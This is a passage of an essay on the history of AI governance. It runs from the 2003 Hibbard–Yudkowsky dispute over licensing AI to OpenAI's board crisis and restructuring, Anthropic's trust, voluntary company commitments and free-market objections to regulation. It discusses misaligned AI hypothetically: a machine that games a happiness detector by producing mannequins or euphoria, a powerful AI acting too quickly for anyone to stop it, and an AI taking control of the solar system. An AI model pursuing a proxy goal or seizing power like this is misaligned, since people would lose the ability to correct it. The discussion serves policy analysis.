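The definition of learning has another gap. AI companies usually train a model and then stop changing its internal settings before releasing it. Hibbard's rule would cover the training, but arguably not the copies that customers use, because those no longer learn.

Placing inspectors inside design teams has held up better, and AI companies returned to the idea in 2026, calling it embedded evaluators. An inspector on site can see whether a company hides test results or builds something it has no licence for, but judging whether the design is safe is much harder. Hibbard put the burden of proof on designers, so the inspector does not have to find the flaw, but if no designer can prove a design safe, the licence system becomes a ban. Hibbard had compared AI with nuclear power, where government staff check designs and operation, and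 noted that Americans had stopped building new plants because they doubted the plants were safe. He saw this as democracy at work, though an opponent of regulation could cite it as a warning against licensing AI.

### Happiness as a legal requirement

Yudkowsky criticised the required goal on the day Hibbard proposed it. Under Hibbard's plan, experts on human behaviour would train software to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the machine would try to produce as much happiness as possible. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could meet this goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins if the software scored them as happy people. He argued that it would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins, and that by then nobody could stop it.

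Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions and learn that happiness comes from things like a loving family, enough food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

The two men argued about this again in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's idea as an example of technical failure in a book chapter. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine could understand what its programmers wanted and still pursue the different goal that its training had produced. If that goal gives tiny smiley faces a high score, the machine has no reason to reject them. Luke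 Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, made the same point in a published exchange of letters, writing that "capability does not imply motivation" (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, 2012).

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard's example of his wife works because he cared about her as well as the sound of her voice, and the required goal might not give a machine that further concern. Neither man had tested what a real system would do, so the mannequins remain a thought experiment. But Hibbard was proposing to make a goal compulsory, and he had no evidence that it was safe, which a legislator would need.

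By 2006 Hibbard had told Yudkowsky that he no longer favoured a fixed detector of happiness. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that machines keep learning from people how to recognise happiness. If Congress had adopted his draft in 2003, the law would have required a goal that he replaced a year later. Yudkowsky had also given up the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. These changes support Yudkowsky's warning against writing one theory of safety into law. They are much weaker evidence against licences, inspections or chip controls, which a government can enforce without choosing a machine's goals.

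### How quickly AI would improve

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, suggested on 23 May that the dispute was mainly about how quickly AI would advance. Some expected a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself rapidly after a breakthrough. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which AI gradually approaches and passes human ability, leaving a role for regulation and careful review by other scientists. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

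Suppose an inspection takes six months. If AI takes ten years to go from human ability to something far greater, inspectors have time to complete twenty inspections in a row, and the legislature has time to correct its mistakes. If it takes a week, only what people did beforehand can make a difference.

Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He wrote that he was not worried about programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, even if they had major social effects, and that he might treat disputes over them as "ordinary politics". His 2003 case against regulation therefore does not cover an AI that defrauds customers or puts people out of work. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, since a machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. He thought that regulation in 2003 would do more harm than good, because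 nothing was yet close to real intelligence. He put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 100%, but did not derive the figure.

But the speed of progress alone cannot settle the question. If progress is fast, the rules have to be ready in advance, as Hibbard's threshold would have been. Such rules help only if someone already knows what to require, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone did. Slow progress gives regulators time to learn, but it also gives companies time to lobby, as the car industry did over fuel tanks. Hibbard expected the powerful to try to manipulate AI in their own interests. By the same reasoning, they would also try to influence his regulator, and he relied on an aggressive public movement to prevent this.

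Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that governments were unlikely to stop AI at any stage. They imagined a "Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was near. Until then, they argued, nobody could separate dangerous research from useful software such as search engines. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards general intelligence and reached no definite conclusion. After the "Sputnik" moment, the technology would look so valuable that some countries would develop it whatever the others did, and treaties would take too long.

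These are good arguments against a ban, but they are weaker against licences, which let the work continue. Hibbard had already answered some of them in 2003. He expected outlaw projects to fall behind because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He called the prospect of unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would cooperate and use their greater wealth to build advanced AI first.

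### Congress, the public or the experts

According to Hibbard, most members of SL4 wanted no regulation of AI. One of them, Samantha Atkins (2003), wrote that most Americans could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so it made no sense to trust the public with regulating AI. Yudkowsky wrote in response to Hibbard's draft regulation, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard later cited messages from both as examples of the "contempt for the democratic process" he saw on the Institute's side. It reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while looking down on ordinary people.

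Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make a faulty design safe. But Hibbard's deeper concern was whose interests an AI would serve, and technical skill gives no one a special right to decide that. A legislature can decide whom a law should protect and leave the engineering to specialists, as it does with medicines.

Hibbard belongs on the left, but Yudkowsky does not fit neatly on the right. Hibbard distrusted large companies, had faith in elected government, and wanted a movement like those for consumers, the environment and social justice. Yudkowsky shared the libertarian suspicion of regulators and disliked anyone who reasoned "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others". But he did not argue that markets would make AI safe. He trusted skilled researchers, preferably ones who already cared about Friendliness.

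Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how it would enforce its design on everyone else without governments. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a kind of operating system for the solar system and prevent people from harming one another. The AI, not its programmers, would decide whether this was a good idea. Even so, it would hold far more power than any agency Hibbard proposed, and voters would have no say.

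By 2012 the two sides had moved closer. Muehlhauser was not sure whether the technical or the political problem was harder. He doubted that educating the public would lead to wise decisions, but added that experts might reason just as badly. He suggested, among other things, persuading a few key researchers to stop advancing AI, and cited Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. But the project finished the bomb without Rotblat, so one resignation may change little. Hibbard still worried most about an AI that served only its wealthy owners and understood their values perfectly.

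### Companies as artificial agents

If organisations were going to set AI's goals, it mattered how they pursued their own. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporations are artificial agents that people already live alongside. He used a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A large company does both, and it also makes plans and stores knowledge in its records and staff. As evidence that a company is distinct from even its most powerful members, he cited Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

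Kuipers thought a corporation itself has no conscience, because it cannot feel shame or guilt. People who break moral rules without breaking the law often stop when others disapprove, but that pressure works poorly on a corporation. He thought companies could still behave well. American law lets directors consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. He hoped companies would find ways to use their employees' moral sense instead of overriding it.

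The comparison is most useful for understanding goals. The machine in Yudkowsky's objection produces smiles much as Wells Fargo staff opened accounts. In both cases, someone rewards a measurable sign of what they want and gets more of that sign, but not necessarily more of what they want.

Goertzel took the comparison further in a blog post, *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012). He argued that public companies have a clearer goal than people do, maximising shareholder value, and that a singularity could make money obsolete, so companies would resist it, perhaps by supporting a controlled AI that limited radical change. Several readers answered that competition would force companies to build more advanced technology whether they liked the result or not. The readers have been right so far, since the companies with the most advanced AI have raced to improve it. One could reply,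 though, that none of these companies yet believes its shares will soon be worthless.

Goertzel mistakenly treated a company as one mind with one aim. A division at Ford or Wells Fargo had its own targets, and what suited the division could hurt the firm. Another reader objected that a corporation is only a group of people under its dominant shareholders, much as Talbott had argued in 2003. Companies also act at human speed, through staff who can refuse an order, leak a document or testify in court. The authorities did stop the false accounts at Wells Fargo, but it took years, and Yudkowsky feared a machine that would leave no time to intervene.

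The difference may shrink as companies use more AI. Kuipers imagined automation ending in a company with no human workers or even shareholders. Such a company could still own property and sign contracts, but it would have no employees who might refuse to do something they thought was wrong.

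## 2015 to 2025: AI companies try to bind themselves

In 2018 Jade Leung, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued that AI companies should take the lead in governing their own technology. Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, pointed out that technology changes faster than legislation, that governments have few people who understand AI, and that each government controls only its own territory. AI companies employ the experts, see new results first and already work across borders.

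Leung assumed that companies wanted profit and argued that this gave them reasons to behave well. A company that restrains itself early may avoid harsher rules later. If it offends the public, it can lose customers and staff. It also needs a functioning society in which to sell its products.

The first reason holds only while companies expect the state to act if they don't. The last reason is weak because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people outside the companies. Leung accepted that companies' interests can diverge from the public's, that only governments can pass laws, and that outside organisations are often needed to check compliance. But she wanted companies to go first, with others following.

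A company that goes first has to make promises, and these matter most when they become expensive to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prepare for this by giving people with no stake in the profits power over the business.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it announced that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). A non-profit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and put the non-profit's board in charge of it.

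OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its published Charter came before their returns. This met Milton Friedman's objection to executives spending owners' money on good causes, because the owners had consented. OpenAI also capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

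The Charter also made a more unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. The Charter left OpenAI to decide which rival qualified, and competition law might also make the promise hard to keep. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that competition authorities could object if rivals agree to limit their output or divide a market, even for safety, and that the risk of an objection may be enough to deter them.

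On paper, then, the board could overrule the chief executive, and the investors could overrule nobody.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It explained only that it had lost confidence in him after a review found he had not been candid with it (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. According to Good Morning America, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

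The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary published by OpenAI, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

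The employees got the board's decision reversed without a court ruling or shareholder vote. They were able to because they could leave together for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them, and the non-profit would then have controlled an empty company. They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Many may also have trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves.

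If WilmerHale was right about the cause, the crisis is weak evidence of how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model. A board that had evidence of danger and was willing to publish it might have kept more of the staff's support. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners or hearing Altman's side. A more careful board could avoid those mistakes, but it would still need the support of employees, who can quit.

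### The restructuring of 2025

Investors had no votes, but they could attach conditions to their money. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says that investors in two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the business a public benefit corporation and the non-profit a separate charity. As the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out, the charity would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

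Two state attorneys general could object to the restructuring. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. After both pressed for changes, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the non-profit would keep control. In October the two officials agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

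The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in the new company. While it keeps them, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

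The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control, its mission or the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto, and the Foundation has to pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. Neither side can end the agreement alone, which makes the conditions much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

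The attorneys general got these terms through charity law, which already applied to OpenAI because its founders chose to make it a nonprofit in 2015. The attorneys general had no such power over Google, Meta or xAI.

Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit did impose a decision in November 2023, but the decision was apparently not about safety, and the non-profit could not make it last. Its board also overlaps heavily with the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, counted 11 Foundation directors a year after the deal, of whom only two, the minimum the agreement required, were not also directors of the company. They were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September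 2026. The other nine have to check decisions that they may have approved as company directors. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their duties, but this is a weak remedy for the conflict of interest.

The restructuring also abolished the cap on profits and gave the Foundation a 26% stake. Altman said the cap had suited a time when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the non-profit had lost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether it lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at ten times that amount. The first $100 billion of payouts would go to them and the rest to the non-profit.

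| Total paid out to owners | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The non-profit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but far worse if it has the enormous success its founders expected from AGI. The old cap on investors' returns could also have affected OpenAI's conduct, because investors who had reached it would have gained nothing more from a profitable but risky release. Shareholders other than the non-profit now receive 74% of any extra profit.

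In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering. WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* gives its value as $852 billion. The previous month Elon Musk, a co-founder, had lost a lawsuit that sought to undo the restructuring. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether he was right. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026), who had campaigned for that intervention, called on the federal securities regulator to take an interest as well, because the Class N shares would let the Foundation control the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Selling would remove the Foundation's financial reason to favour profit, but it would also leave the company under the control of people with no money in it, which new shareholders may resent.

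### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors decide how much weight to give profit, the company's stated public purpose and the people it affects. Only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Someone harmed by a careless release has no claim under Delaware's public benefit corporation law. The status therefore protects a director who wants to delay a model more than it restrains one who wants to release it.

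In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and the number rises in stages to a majority. By mid-2025 they had appointed directors including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Once the trust has elected a majority, those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no direct vote on whether to release a model.

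Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the trustees' consent. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without that consent. The majority required grows as the trust gains power, though Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages. If 80% were required, for example, any group with more than 20% of the votes could block such a change. The trust's protection therefore depends largely on who owns the voting shares. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it, too, was moving towards selling shares to the public, which could change who holds the votes.

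OpenAI's shareholders cannot take away the Foundation's power by their vote alone, and a public official monitors the arrangement. Anthropic's trustees have neither protection, but unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they do not also run the company they oversee. Neither the Foundation nor the trustees had publicly blocked a model's release by the end of 2025.

### What employees could change

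In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The military continued Maven with other suppliers, and Microsoft said it would go on selling AI to the government. An audience member asked Leung about this contrast, and she answered that some companies care about such questions, while others don't "and they can get away with it". In February 2025, almost seven years after publishing its principles, Google removed the ban on weapons from them.

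Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, was in a weaker position than the Maven protesters, who were numerous and hard to replace. Her managers wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it, and she lost her job in December 2020. Google said she had resigned. Gebru said it had fired her, and *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) also describes her departure as a firing. Thousands of employees and academics signed a letter of protest, but she did not return. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell.

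Famous cases reveal little about ordinary workplaces. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced software engineers, about ethical concerns they had faced at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

What happened to a concern depended on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes, and his company investigated at once. On a different project, the same engineer pointed out that rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested a fix, but the client did not care and his manager threatened to fire him. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the whole business and saw no point in telling the founders. Some got their way by presenting an ethical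 concern as a commercial one. A researcher who disliked a project to identify strangers' faces argued that they were short of staff, and persuaded his managers to build a simpler system that checks whether two pictures show the same person.

Some projects failed when a crucial engineer resigned, but in other cases the company hired a replacement. Workers with dependants or with visas tied to their jobs found it hardest to refuse.

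Because the participants volunteered and described their own conduct, the study cannot show how common these experiences are. A larger survey suggests that regret, at least, is widespread. More than half of its 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company (IT Brew, 2026).

People whose job is ethics face similar limits. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Few colleagues openly opposed the ethics staff. But product managers controlled budgets and schedules, and often consulted the ethics staff just before a launch, when serious changes would mean missing the deadline. Companies also promoted people for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern trying to make a platform more cautious was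 expected to prove that harm would cost the company more than caution would, and he never saw anyone manage it. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the friendships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

These accounts fit Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which employees who are paid a bonus for measurable work neglect their other work. One interviewee thought it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made ethics or fairness one of the company's main measures. Kerr's example of the insurance clerks gives reason to doubt this, since staff might learn to improve the score without improving the product. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may be missing both the worst and the best workplaces.

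Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and added, "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept public disclosure if those channels failed. Some states later passed laws protecting AI company employees who report risks.

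The signatories had seen the structures from inside, but they wanted freedom to speak, so they had a reason to stress how little else worked. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, considers even protected whistle-blowers too weak a check on companies. She would give every AI company a second board, elected by its workers, with a veto over major decisions. Such a board might have stopped Maven sooner at Google in 2018, but at OpenAI in 2023 it would probably have backed Altman against the directors who were meant to put the mission first. Workers know more than outsiders about what a company is building, but those who own shares in the company also profit from what it builds.

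### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

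At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and firms from Asia and the Middle East, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Several missed the deadline, and some developers later loosened the frameworks they had published.

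In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

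The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta had 67% each, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

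A company could score zero without breaking a commitment, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Some high scores are equally uninformative, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no models that produce either. The wording of the commitments was often so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as, for example, protecting children.

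The scores also do not measure whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Measuring a promise's effect requires comparing companies that made it with similar companies that did not.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Andrew King and Michael Lenox made this comparison for chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant part-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code on pollution and safety that all its members had to adopt. At the time of the study, the code had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members who ignored it.

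King and Lenox used about ten years of data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for differences such as size and type of production. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the code began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. A likely explanation is that a company could benefit from the code's reputation without following it, since outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones.

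A statistical adjustment can miss differences between the two groups, but the result still counts against any code that relies on peer pressure alone. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. An explosion stops production and may kill a company's own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will keep promises to prevent failures that embarrass or endanger them, and neglect promises that mainly protect other people.

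The chemical study was possible only because a 1986 federal law required factories to disclose their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the code. Researchers had no comparable data on AI companies in 2024, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

### Promises that became law

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that they let companies try out practices that legislators can copy. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The Seoul commitments spread the practice to companies that had shown less interest in it. When California made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers in 2025, the companies could hardly call the requirement impossible, because several already had them. The published frameworks had given legislators an example of what Yudkowsky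 challenged Hibbard to name in 2003, a rule that a government could enforce.

California might have acted even without the voluntary frameworks. Copying them into law also lets the industry write the first draft of its own regulation, and a law that requires only what companies already do may change little at the best of them. It can still change the others, because it would bind every company, and Wang and colleagues found a gap of 70 percentage points between the first-ranked company and the last-ranked.

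Leung's example was the companies that make DNA to order. They voluntarily began checking whether customers might be trying to build something dangerous, and a few years later the US government adopted the practice as policy. But the 2010 federal guidance was also voluntary, so a customer turned away by one supplier could still look for another that did not check.

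## 2014 to 2024: The case for freedom, and California's first attempt at a law

Many people accept that a law can bind companies that would never have made a voluntary commitment, but still oppose special governance because they expect the law to do more harm than the conduct it prevents. Their five arguments concern the right to build things, the limits of what officials know, the influence of large companies, the danger of a powerful state, and the benefits that regulation prevents. A person can accept any of these and reject the others. Most came up in California in 2024, when the legislature passed a bill on the largest AI models and the governor had to decide whether to sign it.

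### Permission to build and publish

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in his 2014 book of that name. The phrase means that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms after they appear. Under the opposite rule, the precautionary principle, inventors must first show that their inventions are safe. Thierer argued that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes. His model was the commercial internet. In the 1990s anyone in the United States could start an online service without a licence, and American companies came to lead the industry.

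In 1996 Congress also passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The internet therefore grew under rules more lenient than ordinary law, so its success does not show what happens when companies are free to build but must pay for the harm that follows.

The right to build software is partly a right to speak. Programmers publish code to show one another how something works, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code. Some AI developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and change them. An agency that had to approve each release would be deciding who may publish. But the court added that national security can outweigh the protection, and no court has settled whether the First Amendment covers weights, which, unlike source code,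 people can't read.

An inventor needs nobody's permission to risk her own money, but a catastrophe would kill people who had not agreed to the risk. Thierer accepted restrictions where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so he and his critics disagree mainly about how much evidence is enough and who has to supply it. Dealing with harms afterwards also works only if the company can pay for them and stop them from continuing. A developer can stop the harm from a faulty chatbot by fixing it, but it cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of strangers have copied them.

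### What a regulator can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, and no planner could collect it in time. Prices let people coordinate without a planner. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, drew on Hayek's argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Applied to AI, the argument is that a company's engineers know things about a model that officials do not, and that the officials' knowledge will be out of date by the time they write it into a rule.

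*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories on the discussion forum LessWrong, depicts the result. Alice works on safety at an AI company. A federal agency will not approve the company's new model because it is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She worries about unexplored dangerous capabilities, but Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. Her manager agrees that the rules are out of date, but says he will fire her unless she works only on getting the agency's approval.

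The story is invented, but the mechanism is the one Holmström and Milgrom described, with a regulator in place of the employer.

Hayek recognised that this argument does not cover externalities. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that prices do not reflect harms such as factory smoke, and that the state may restrict poisonous substances without damaging competition. AI companies also lack some of the knowledge that regulators lack, since nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

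A legislature can also use the engineers' knowledge by requiring a company to write its own safety plan, follow it and publish the results. Someone must still judge whether the plan is any good. Courts do this in negligence cases partly by comparing a company with its more careful competitors, which works badly if the whole industry is careless.

### Who benefits from the rules

George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers its regulator to its own advantage. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million consumers $5 a year and brings ten companies $100 million each. No consumer will spend a day fighting the rule to save $5, but each company has good reason to spend millions defending it. One of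 Stigler's examples was the US airline regulator, which had not let a new company into the main long-distance market since 1938.

The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long took this further in *Corporations versus the Market; or, Whip Conflation Now*, which Cato Unbound published in 2008. He argued that large corporations depend on the state and fear real competition. Some of the state's favours are obvious, such as subsidies and tariffs. Others are less obvious, such as the taxpayer-built roads that Wal-Mart uses to ship its goods. Fees, licences and minimum capital requirements burden new firms most, and high quality standards can price out cheaper competitors. Long added that big companies had lobbied for much of the existing regulation and drafted some of it. He expected firms in a free market to be smaller and more numerous.

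Long's argument is also awkward for business. He complained that the state often shields polluters from lawsuits, and noted that some libertarians consider limited liability incompatible with a free market. Someone who applied his argument consistently might want AI developers to pay for all the harm they cause, which is more than most regulators ask.

Andreessen applied the idea of capture to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. For Andreessen, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from barriers to competition. He had some evidence, because Sam Altman had told a Senate committee a few weeks earlier that the government should license the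 most powerful models. Andreessen also stood to benefit from his own position, since lower barriers would help the startups his firm invested in.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* shows how licensing could have this effect. In one story, a small team applies to use computers for a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency rejects the application but approves requests from defence contractors, whose staff know the officials and whose projects fit the forms. In another, Congress bans training large models without a licence. Useful open models disappear, everyone has to buy from a few big companies, and those companies' profits double.

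Supporters of regulation have not always taken this seriously. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under the LessWrong copy of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that they had not thought much about how capture might make catastrophic risks worse.

In 1978 Congress began to abolish the board's control over airline routes and fares, but it kept the agency that regulates safety, and flying remained very safe. So capture can be reversed, and it seems to do the most damage where officials decide who may compete. Safety regulators can also be captured, though. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the design.

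Companies can also profit from having no rule, as carmakers did while they delayed the fuel-tank standard. An industry's influence on politics therefore does not show whether a new law would help that industry. A better clue is which companies support the law and which oppose it.

### A state that controls AI

Andreessen also expected people to do almost everything through AI, which would give enormous power to whoever decides what it may do or say. He feared that a small group would use government to impose its views on everyone else. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts governments' motives more generally. It divides the risks into misuse by people and misalignment, in which an AI acts against human interests, and argues that governments are bad at managing both. It claims that they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at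 everyone else's expense when dealing with misuse, and that no government was even considering the kind of regulation that would help with misalignment.

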